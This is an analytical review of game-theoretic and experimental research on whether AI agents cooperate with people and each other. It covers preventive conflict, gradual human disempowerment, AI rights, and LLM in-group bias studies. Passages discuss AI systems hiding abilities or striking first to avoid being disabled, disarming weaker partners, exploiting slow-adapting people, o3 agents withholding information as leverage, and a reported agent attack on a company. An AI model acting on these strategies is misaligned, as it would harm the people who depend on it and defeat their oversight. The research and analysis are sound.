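Uncertainty about when the agent will become independent can also preserve cooperation. Suppose o is 0 for now, but after every round the agent has a chance u of becoming permanently independent. The agent then discounts future cooperation by δ(1 − u) instead of δ. If δ = 0.5, this stays at or above 1/3 as long as u is at most 1/3. Cooperation can therefore survive even if both sides expect it to last only three rounds on average, although it would unravel if they knew it would end after exactly 100 rounds.

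But not every kind of uncertainty sustains cooperation. If both sides know that independence will come by round 100 at the latest, backward induction still applies, starting from the last possible round. The same happens if they expect u to rise above 1/3 at some known date and stay there. So a shared belief that progress will soon speed up could end cooperation now, even if nobody can say when the agent will become independent.

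### Fighting before the balance shifts

The weaker side may do more than stop cooperating. If it still has the power to do harm but expects to lose it, it may use that power while it can. Political scientists call this preventive war.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because wars are expensive and risky, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He finds essentially two reasons why rational states might not reach it. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

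Fearon's model of preventive war involves only the commitment problem. Two states divide something valuable in every period. State A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂ from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war, and nothing can stop it. B therefore attacks at once if δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor and k is what the war costs B. At δ = 0.9 the right side is only k/100, so a large rise in A's power will usually be enough to make B attack.

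B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack and the two sides understand each other. A might sincerely want to promise restraint, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to this mechanism and shows that the speed of the change matters. War breaks out if one period's shift in what the two sides could get by fighting exceeds what they would save by keeping the peace. In an invented example, the prize is worth 1 per period and δ = 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. War destroys a fifth of it. The rising state's chance of winning is 30% now and 80% from the next period on.

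- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 8, or 5.6.
- If it waits, it can keep the whole prize for one period. From then on, the rising state could get 6.4 by fighting and will accept no less. The declining state keeps 3.6, worth 3.24 today, for a total of 4.24.

The declining state therefore attacks, although both states would be better off with any permanent division that gave it between 56% and 76% of the prize. If the rising state's chance of winning instead rose by one percentage point per period, the declining state could make small concessions along the way, get 7.6 in total, and have no reason to fight.

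Uncertainty helps here too. If the sudden jump has the same chance of happening in every period, the declining state attacks only if that chance is above about 24%. Below that, it does better to enjoy its position while it lasts. (Powell notes that his general condition allows for random shifts in power; the 24% comes from applying the same reasoning to these numbers.)

Fearon's historical evidence is only suggestive. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, which made them more willing to risk war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the war. He also mentions that a rising state could remedy the problem by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting their rivals make compensating gains.

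A weak partner's power to hurt a strong agent, which the harm term in the outside-option formula represents, helps sustain cooperation as long as both expect that power to last. Once they expect it to disappear, the weak partner has a motive to strike while it still can, and the strong agent has a motive to disarm the weak partner first.

In the extreme case, a single successful attack makes retaliation impossible. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, however patient they are, because a dead opponent can't retaliate. But the gunslingers have nothing to trade, whereas an agent that still benefits greatly from its partner has a reason to keep that partner alive, though not necessarily to treat it well.

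*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to competition between states over artificial superintelligence. It argues that both, but especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. On Powell's analysis, the risk would depend largely on how suddenly the new system changed the balance of power and how clearly rivals foresaw the change. An attack would also make sense only if it had a good chance of stopping the project, since otherwise it would bring the losses of war without preventing the shift in power.

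### Does exploitation undermine itself?

A more hopeful argument is that a powerful agent can't exploit others for long, because they will change their behaviour. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it as though the world did not respond to it. The paper argues that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt once such a system is deployed, so it performs worse than its tests predicted. In one of the paper's scenarios, restaurant-booking agents in a city make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and the city ends up with empty tables and hundreds of people who can't get dinner.

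Trivedi and colleagues call this the *self-undermining property*. The more aggressively a system exploits patterns in others' past behaviour, the faster they abandon those patterns. In the mathematical version, a change that improves the system's results in training makes its results in deployment worse. The proof separates the effect of such a change into two parts, the direct gain while everyone else stays the same and the loss from their response. The loss is larger if:

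- the others choose their best response to the system, and adjust it smoothly as the system changes;
- the gain depends on their not changing;
- their response hurts whoever deployed the system;
- the response is strong enough to outweigh the gain.

This argument is sound under its conditions, but a strong agent may be able to escape the last two. Suppose a purchasing agent extracts an extra 1 per round from a supplier, and the supplier responds by holding back parts worth 1.5 to the agent. The exploitation then leaves the agent worse off. But if the agent can get two thirds of those parts elsewhere, it loses only 0.5 from the supplier's response and comes out ahead. Its capability has made the supplier's best response ineffective, just as a high o or a low h weakens a threat in the repeated game.

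Delay has a similar effect. Let the agent gain 1 per round until the others respond, and lose some amount L per round from then on, compared with never having exploited them. At δ = 0.9, exploitation is a mistake only if L is large enough:

| Rounds before the others respond | L needed to deter exploitation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 7.2 |

Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update AI systems within days, while skills, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years to change. They treat this difference in speed as a source of instability, but it also means an exploiter may collect most of its gains before anyone can act against it.

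Some of the examples also involve adaptation that makes people weaker. Radiologists who rely on AI diagnosis may lose the skill to catch its errors, and people who use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way without it. These changes may well be harmful, but they tend to make users more dependent on the product, so a company that cared only about its own sales might welcome them. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high are another awkward case, because customers bear the loss and the firms may profit for as long as customers have nowhere else to go.

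Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough system could predict how others will adapt and plan for it. They reply that large deployments create unprecedented situations, that people react to being predicted, and that there are too many possible joint responses to model. They note that decades of better models have not made financial markets predictable over long periods, because traders respond to the forecasts. But markets are an unusually favourable example for this reply, because anyone who finds a profitable pattern faces many well-funded rivals who can quickly copy or counter the strategy. A system dealing with people who can't respond effectively would not need to predict them very well.

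They also argue that prediction would not be enough, because arrangements between people have to be legitimate to last. People who think a system has bypassed them will resist it, work around it or withdraw. The same difficulty applies here, because withdrawal seriously threatens only a system that needs their participation.

Trivedi and colleagues also answer the objection that competition will weed out uncooperative systems without any special effort. They argue that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with identifiable partners and enough time for reputation and punishment to work. AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries, and developers can retrain them or release them under another name. This reply is convincing, but it also limits their own argument, because it is harder to respond to an agent that nobody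 can identify.

What remains is still important. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society settles on good arrangements rather than bad ones, and a system can damage that process whether or not it suffers for it. They also give developers a practical reason to test AI systems against agents that adapt. But their argument does not show that exploitation is bad for the exploiter when its victims are slow, weak or easy to replace. A system trained against adaptive opponents might learn to cooperate with them, or it might learn to keep them from adapting. (They expect more capable systems to exploit others more aggressively, which experiments on AI models can test.)

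### When people become replaceable

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could become the weaker side without any AI system attacking it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do all this work better or more cheaply, firms and governments lose much of their practical reason to keep people satisfied.

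In the formula, o rises because an employer or a state can do without people, and h falls because strikes and revolts become less disruptive. Nobody has to intend this, since each firm that replaces a worker may be responding to competition, and each government that automates an office may be trying to save money. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses can reinforce each other. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over the state, so they find it harder to get laws passed that would protect their economic position.

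Some object that people could own the AI systems and live off the income, or that voters could use the power they still have to secure pensions, public ownership or limits on automation. Both are possible, but they rely on somebody continuing to enforce property and voting rights after the owners and voters have stopped being useful. That enforcement could continue. Most societies support many people who can't work and couldn't put up much resistance, though partly because others care about them or expect to need the same support one day. The disagreement is largely over whether laws and shared values can protect people whom nobody depends on, or whether they have lasted this long because people depended on one another.

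The speed of the change also matters. People who know they are losing bargaining power have a reason to demand lasting guarantees early, but if the loss is gradual, there may never be a moment when enough of them agree that they have to act. Slow change reduces the motive for preventive conflict in Powell's model, and in this case it could also reduce people's motive to defend themselves in time.

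### Rights as a basis for trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using trade to keep the peace between people and AI systems that have their own goals and are capable enough to threaten humanity. The law today treats such systems as property, so people may switch them off or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, people do best to disable the AI system, and the AI system does best to resist or disempower them.

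One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from many small exchanges and would lose those gains by attacking, so each would have a reason to keep the peace even if it did not care about the other. Promising to treat AI systems kindly would not have the same effect, because they would have little reason to believe a promise they could not enforce.

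The proposal fits the repeated game well as long as each side would be worse off without the other. If peaceful trade is worth 2 per round to an AI system, and a conflict would leave it with nothing, it needs only modest patience to keep the peace. If it could later get more than 2 per round without the other side, trade alone would no longer restrain it. Owning property could speed this up, since a system that can save its earnings can also buy the computers and machines that make it independent.

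According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading, because it can concentrate on what it does best and leave other work to its partner. But the principle compares trade only with no trade. It does not guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger party will gain more from trade than from seizing the weaker party's land, energy and equipment. If an AI system would get 2.5 per round from seizure and 2 from trade, it would benefit from trade but benefit more from seizure.

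Contract law might restrain an AI system for longer if the system also needs contracts with other AI systems. If it cheated a person, it would then risk losing its more valuable dealings with those systems, much as linking two games can sustain cooperation in the less valuable one. This works only if the other AI systems take into account how it treats people. If they consider only how it treats them, the law could keep protecting trade among AI systems but stop protecting people.

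People who expect AI systems to outgrow the need for trade may want to disable them while that is still possible. AI systems that expect to be disabled have a reason to hide their abilities or act first. Rights could reduce the danger by making peace more valuable to both sides in the meantime, but they do not remove the expected shift in power.

### Whether a stronger agent can bind itself

Capable agents might be able to solve the commitment problem directly. States can't show each other their future intentions, but two AI systems might exchange their code, allow audits or hand part of their resources to a mechanism that enforces an agreement. A rising agent could use these methods to promise not to exploit its future strength. If the promise were credible, cooperation could continue and the declining side would have no reason to strike.

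Even very capable agents face several obstacles to agreement. During a race, revealing code or accepting restrictions may leave an agent vulnerable to rivals before the agreement protects it. It may be too hard to check what a complex program will do in every situation, and its owner might replace it anyway. Binding commitments can even cause conflict. If two agents each commit to taking 60% of the same prize before learning of the other's commitment, neither can back down. An agent that wants others to do badly may prefer a fight to every settlement on offer, so better information and enforcement would not change its choice.

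Unequal capability makes verification even harder. A strong agent may be able to inspect a weak one thoroughly, while the weak one can't tell whether the code it has received is complete or what that code will do. The side that most needs a guarantee may therefore be least able to check it. People could ask another AI system to examine the code, but they would then have to know whether that system would report honestly.

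## Do AI agents favour their own group?

People who ask one AI system to check another rely on the first not to side with the second. An agent that favoured other AI systems, or just its own team, could exclude outsiders even if nobody had given it that goal. Most experiments on this give agents group labels and measure whom they help or believe.

### Choosing partners by colour

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which reports an early experiment with simple learning agents, distinguishes two reasons for preferring one group. *Taste-based discrimination* is an intrinsic preference for the group's members. *Statistical discrimination* is choosing partners by a visible trait because that trait has correlated with good behaviour in the chooser's experience.

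Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents in a game where players crossed a river in two-seat boats to collect apples. A boat moved quickly only if both rowers paddled. If one flailed instead, a partner who was paddling lost points. Every player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it. Each learner trained among fixed programs, half of which paddled and half of which flailed. In the most biased communities, every paddler was one colour and every flailer was the other. The researchers then moved the learner to a community where colour was unrelated to how players rowed.

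Learners from strongly biased communities kept choosing partners by colour. An agent that chooses at random scores roughly between −10 and 10 on the index of colour bias. In the last of two races, agents without memory averaged 21.4 and agents with memory averaged 14.1. With eight races, the averages were 13.2 and 4.6. Memory and repeated meetings both reduced the bias, but no type of agent reliably learned to ignore colour.

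This was a mistake, judged by the agents' own rewards. Suppose, in the paper's mathematical model, that half of all potential partners cooperate, mutual cooperation is worth 3, and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. Over eight rounds, an agent that chooses partners only by colour earns 12 on average, while one that also drops partners who defect earns about 21. The learners in the boat race got their rewards from apples and rowing, so their discrimination did not come from a preference for purple or teal.

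### A label and a history

In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and membership has no consequences, as *Truth or Tribe* (2026) recounts. Several researchers have since reported the same of language models, the AI systems behind most current agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) asks how much of this favouritism comes from the group label and how much from what the agents have seen each other do.

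The experiment has three steps:

1. Eight agents, known only as A1 to A8, join two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold.
2. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Its log records what it gave and received, and everyone's group.
3. Each agent then makes a series of separate one-shot choices. The choices that Chen compares differ in one respect, such as whether the agent can see its log or the labels.

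Favouritism is the number of points the insider gets minus the number the outsider gets, so an even split scores 0 and giving everything to the insider scores 10. In the costless version of the task, the agent can't keep any points. In the other version it can, so every point it gives away is a point lost. Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, which Anthropic makes. These six show the range of results:

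| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving has a cost | Added by history, giving is free | Added by history, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
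| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Among the twelve OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. History then had a larger effect than the label, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect of history grew with the number of rounds, although on GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after two. On GPT-4.1 mini, ten rounds of history also added about 3.5 points of favouritism between two newcomers whom the agent knew only by their labels.

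The task in which agents give up nothing by their choice hides the effect of history, because they already give most of the points to the insider based on the label alone. Chen argues that the strong group bias reported in earlier studies of language models, which all used such choices, was a kind of performance.

However, part of the drop in the label effect occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give. An agent that keeps seven points has only three left, so its favouritism can't exceed three. In one of Chen's tests, agents with the option to keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. That is about 43% of what they gave away, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1 mini in the costless task, so the label still mattered a good deal to how agents divided what they gave. The effect of history is complicated in a similar way, because most models kept far fewer points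 after seeing ten rounds of giving.

The results also depend on how Chen words the task. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini (from 3.77 to −0.10) and reduced it on GPT-4o (from 2.45 to 0.58). On the nine stronger OpenAI models, the effect stayed above 2 under all four wordings. Chen therefore makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine, and treats the size of any effect as uncertain by about 2 points either way.

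### What the agents copy

To find out what agents take from a history, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. In one script each group favours itself, in another everyone splits evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favours the other group. A fourth script sets a person's record against the group's. Each group favours itself, but the particular insider the agent must judge has been stingy to it and the particular outsider has been generous. With labels hidden and giving costly, favouritism was as follows:

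| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
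| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. This reversal would not happen if the models had a fixed preference for their own side, or if they were merely repeating what they had read about Tajfel's experiments, as critics of such studies often suggest.

Eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider over the stingy insider, while the four smallest sided with the group. In the terms used earlier, the eleven practised conditional exclusion towards agents they knew. Towards strangers they had nothing to go on except the label, so they fell back on what they had seen of the group. (Showing the labels pushed some mid-sized models back towards the group. GPT-4.1 went from −1.6 to +0.5.)

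GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had seemed not to favour insiders in the live games, where Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But both models strongly favoured insiders after a script in which others had done so. Astra had opened every live game with an even split, so it saw only even splits. Its fairness was self-sustaining, much like one equilibrium of a repeated game, and a few agents that favoured insiders at the start might have led it to a different equilibrium.

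Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. This suggests some reluctance to favour its own group, whatever the others do.

Chen concludes that these agents favour their own group because they conform to behaviour they have observed. That fits the results well, but an agent that only returned favours would often act the same way, because a group that favours its own members also treats the agent well. When Chen offered agents a free change of group, most of those who stayed gave reciprocity as their reason. An experiment could distinguish copying from reciprocity by having the agent watch two groups it had never dealt with, or by placing it in a group that favoured its other members but always left the agent out.

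### Betrayal and changing sides

Chen tested something close to the second of these cases. Two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less to the members who had taken no active part. It usually kept eight or nine of its ten points rather than giving them to outsiders. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to join another group, at least 92% of the mistreated agents did so on 14 of the models.

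A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored favouritism more than an apology or repayment from the offenders. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its own group was 9.3 after a reprimand, compared with 6.9 if the offenders had returned the points, 6.1 if they had apologised, and 2.3 if nobody had done anything. Groups of these agents might therefore respond well to in-group policing. But the reprimands were for mistreating an insider. Masuda's model of group reputation suggests that cooperation between groups depends on insiders also objecting when a member mistreats an outsider, which Chen did not test.

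Agents that had been treated well seldom left. Chen offered agents 2,304 free chances to change group, and the groups differed greatly in wealth. On eight of the fifteen models no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10% did, even though members of the poorest group could have joined the richest. But agents that Chen's scripts moved anyway showed little loyalty to their old group. When they had to choose between a stranger from the old group and one from the new, they favoured the one from the new group on 14 of the 15 models. If their favouritism had come from an objective tied to the old group, they should have kept favouring that group after the move.

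### When the outsiders are human

Chen's societies contained only AI agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested how agents behave when they believe the other group is human. They gave 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, the roles of students at one school. Each agent chose among 13 ways to allocate points between two other students. Option 1 was best for an insider and worst for an outsider, while option 7 treated them about equally. In one set of choices, option 1 gave the insider 19 points and took 14 from the outsider, and option 7 took 2 from each.

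If both recipients came from the same group, agents chose close to the middle, with averages between about 6.5 and 7.2. If one was an insider and the other an outsider, the average depended on what the agents believed about the outsider:

| Outsider's loss per point the insider gains (roughly) | Outsider is an AI agent | Outsider is presented as human | Agent doubts that the outsider is human |
|---|---|---|---|
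| **2 points** | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| **1 point** | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| **Half a point** | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents favoured members of their own group over other AI agents but treated supposed humans about as well as insiders. They favoured insiders again when the experimenters led them to doubt that the people were real. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains an underlying group bias only while the model believes a human is involved. A simple check that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' stored beliefs brought their choices back to the midpoint between favouring insiders and favouring outsiders.

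The allocators never received points from their own choices, so Chen's criticism of tasks in which agents give up nothing applies. Chen also tested GPT-4o mini, and found a label effect of 2.7 points when the giver lost nothing and 1.5 when it lost something. The bias that Wang and colleagues measured would therefore probably be smaller if agents had something to lose. The difference between humans and AI agents is more reliable because allocators had nothing to lose in either condition, but it doesn't show that the model would give up anything to treat a human fairly. It also comes from one small model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

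An agent that thinks no real person will receive the points may see no harm in favouring its team, however much it cares about people, so its favouritism is poor evidence of hostility to humans. It is better evidence of a practical risk, because an agent that mistakes a real customer for a simulation might treat the customer just as badly.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found a different pattern in a study of trust. Twelve models answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled as fellow AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human and unlabelled conditions could easily be due to chance, so the models gave extra weight to other AI systems without clearly distrusting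 people. When the labels were arbitrary colour groups, the rates were 16.4% for members of the model's own group and 4.2% for outsiders. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* compares eight models' stated trust in human experts and algorithms with their choices between the two after seeing examples of how each performed. The two measures do not agree. So it would be premature to say that AI systems generally favour each other over people, and asking a model whom it trusts is not a good way to find out.

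### Labels in teams with a shared goal

Labels can also do harm among agents that all want the same outcome. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families in games that the whole team won or lost together. In one game, three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. No agent gained from having a leader of its own family.

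Teams divided into factions in all 24 experiments where agents could see family labels, and in none of the 12 without labels. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the factions mostly followed the false labels instead of the real families. Meaningless colours had the same effect. On average, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81% and raised the number of rounds needed by 30%.

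This need not conflict with Chen's finding that a bare label does little once something is at stake, because an agent in the leadership game gives up nothing by backing a candidate with its own label and has few other reasons to prefer one candidate. The label gives each faction an obvious favourite, and the factions then obstruct each other. Agents also see how others vote in each round, so a small initial bias can give them a pattern to copy.

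Theory suggests that bias towards one's own group need not be widespread to divide agents along group lines. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulate 100 agents that learn opinions from one another and trust those who agree with them. Even without bias, the agents can split into two hostile camps unrelated to their group labels. If enough agents are somewhat more tolerant of messages from their own group, the camps match the labels. The outcome depends on both the strength of the bias and the number of agents that have it, so testing one agent alone cannot predict it.

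### From conduct to objectives

None of these studies directly shows that an AI agent has an exclusionary objective. In Chen's task where the agent gives away its own points, the recipient gains exactly one point for each point given. An agent that puts a weight of 1 on its own welfare and 1.2 on an insider's would give all ten points to the insider, whether its weight on an outsider's welfare was 1.1 or 0. So even the most extreme favouritism Chen observed is compatible with an agent that values outsiders more than itself.

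The choices in Wang and colleagues' experiment are a little more informative. An agent that cared about insiders and gave outsiders no weight would always pick option 1, which gives the insider the most. The agents' average choices were well above 1, and they favoured insiders less when doing so hurt outsiders more. On average, then, they behaved as if they gave some weight to outsiders' losses. This is weak evidence, because a habit of picking middle options would also raise the average.

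Fair conduct is equally hard to interpret. An indifferent agent may split evenly because everyone around it does, as Astra's live games show, or because it expects to need the outsiders later. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated in an attack on an outside company. This doesn't establish that they favoured their own group, because agents can work together without valuing each other's welfare or disregarding that of outsiders.

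A better test would let an agent help an outsider when no insider wants the same points, nobody is watching and the two will never meet again. In a donation game where the recipient gains b = 3 points, an agent that places zero weight on the outsider's welfare would give up nothing, while one with a weight of 0.2 would give up as much as 0.6 points. Raising the required sacrifice until the agent refuses would provide an estimate of its weight. Repeating the test after different histories would show whether the weight is stable or depends on whom the agent has interacted with.

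## Do more capable AI agents cooperate more?

Some AI agents withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents, all copies of one model, work at a fictional company for twenty rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four pieces and earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and the sender keeps a copy. The agents are told to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

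Answering a request takes nothing from the agent that answers it (c = 0 in the donation game). An agent that gives the others' revenue any positive weight should therefore answer every request, while one that gives it no weight loses nothing whether it answers or not. A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as possible completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of this ceiling, compared with 50% for its less capable relative o3-mini and 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

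Yadav and colleagues found that general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, hardly predicted the results across eight models (r = 0.16). These ratings are based on which of two models' answers people prefer. With only eight models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The study is better evidence that a more capable model can do much worse than a weaker one.

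### Unwilling or unable

An agent team can fail because its members won't share or because they are bad at asking for information and submitting finished work. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If software sends all the requests, a low score suggests that the agents are not sharing. If software answers all the requests, a low score suggests incompetence. As a percentage of the ceiling, the models achieved:

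| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

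The evidence of unwillingness to cooperate is strongest for o3. It did almost perfectly when it didn't have to decide whether to share information, and 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the task was for sale. If ten agents all wait to receive something before they give anything, they get very little work done.

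Yadav and colleagues reach the same diagnosis for o3-mini, but less convincingly. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and hardly mentioned withholding in its notes. Its score fell only when software began sending requests on every agent's behalf. It also started leaving finished tasks unsubmitted, so it may have lost track because there were so many messages.

Yadav and colleagues then tried three simple remedies: a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent; an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for and submit tasks at once; and hiding the other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while the protocol raised it only to 63. For GPT-5-mini the protocol worked better, raising output from 79 tasks to 157, compared with 137 for the bonus.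 This doesn't fit well with the idea that incentives fix unwillingness and protocols fix incompetence, since GPT-5-mini had also seemed unwilling. Perhaps a direct order to share also gets unwilling agents to do it.

With the bonus, an agent gains by sharing even if it gives no weight to the others' welfare. If each piece is worth a quarter of a $10,000 task to the recipient, only an agent with a welfare weight below −0.4 would give up $1,000 to withhold it. Yet o3 left about three in ten requests unanswered. Confusion or a habit of bargaining seems a more likely explanation than hostility that strong.

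Hiding information raised output by 29% for o3-mini but lowered it by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been using the public information to coordinate.

Larger teams also had trouble. With twenty agents instead of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the ceiling fell from 79% to 73%, and DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks than it had with ten. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the results are weak evidence of how any current model would behave.

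### When ability helps and when it hurts

Greater ability had mixed effects on cooperation in earlier, simpler programs. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents in two games where cooperating took a series of moves rather than a single choice. In Gathering, the players collected apples and could temporarily knock each other out with a beam. In Wolfpack, two wolves earned more if both were close to the prey when one caught it.

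Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. A plausible reason is that larger networks are better at learning difficult behaviour. The difficult part is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

Language models faced a similar problem in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which they harvested a shared renewable resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller models consistently depleted the resource despite good intentions. More ability could well help here, because an agent has to work out how much it can take without ruining the resource. According to Yadav and colleagues, prompting the models to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also made their harvests more sustainable. These were 2024 models, and current models may not make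 the same mistakes.

### Reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues instead studied contributions to a common pot. Seven agents played fifteen rounds, choosing between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. Each agent also received a separate allowance of 20 tokens per round, so everyone would earn 52 per round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

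The study compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer:

| Model | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** (ordinary) | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o** (ordinary) | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| **o1-mini** (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| **o1-preview** (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 |
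| **o3-mini, medium effort** (reasoning) | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning itself caused selfishness. Its earnings still fell to less than the 40 tokens available if nobody contributed, probably because of punishment. At high effort, o3-mini's agents used almost as many punishments as rewards, whereas GPT-4o's agents did not punish at all.

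The prompts also didn't tell agents what to aim for. Reasoning models may have been more likely to assume that they should maximise their own tokens, as is usual in such games. In that case the experiment measured which goal the models assumed, and an explicit instruction might have changed their behaviour. The models tested are also all obsolete now.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which includes somewhat newer models, found no consistent effect of reasoning on cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 39.8% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model (36.6% against 31.0%).

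### Memory

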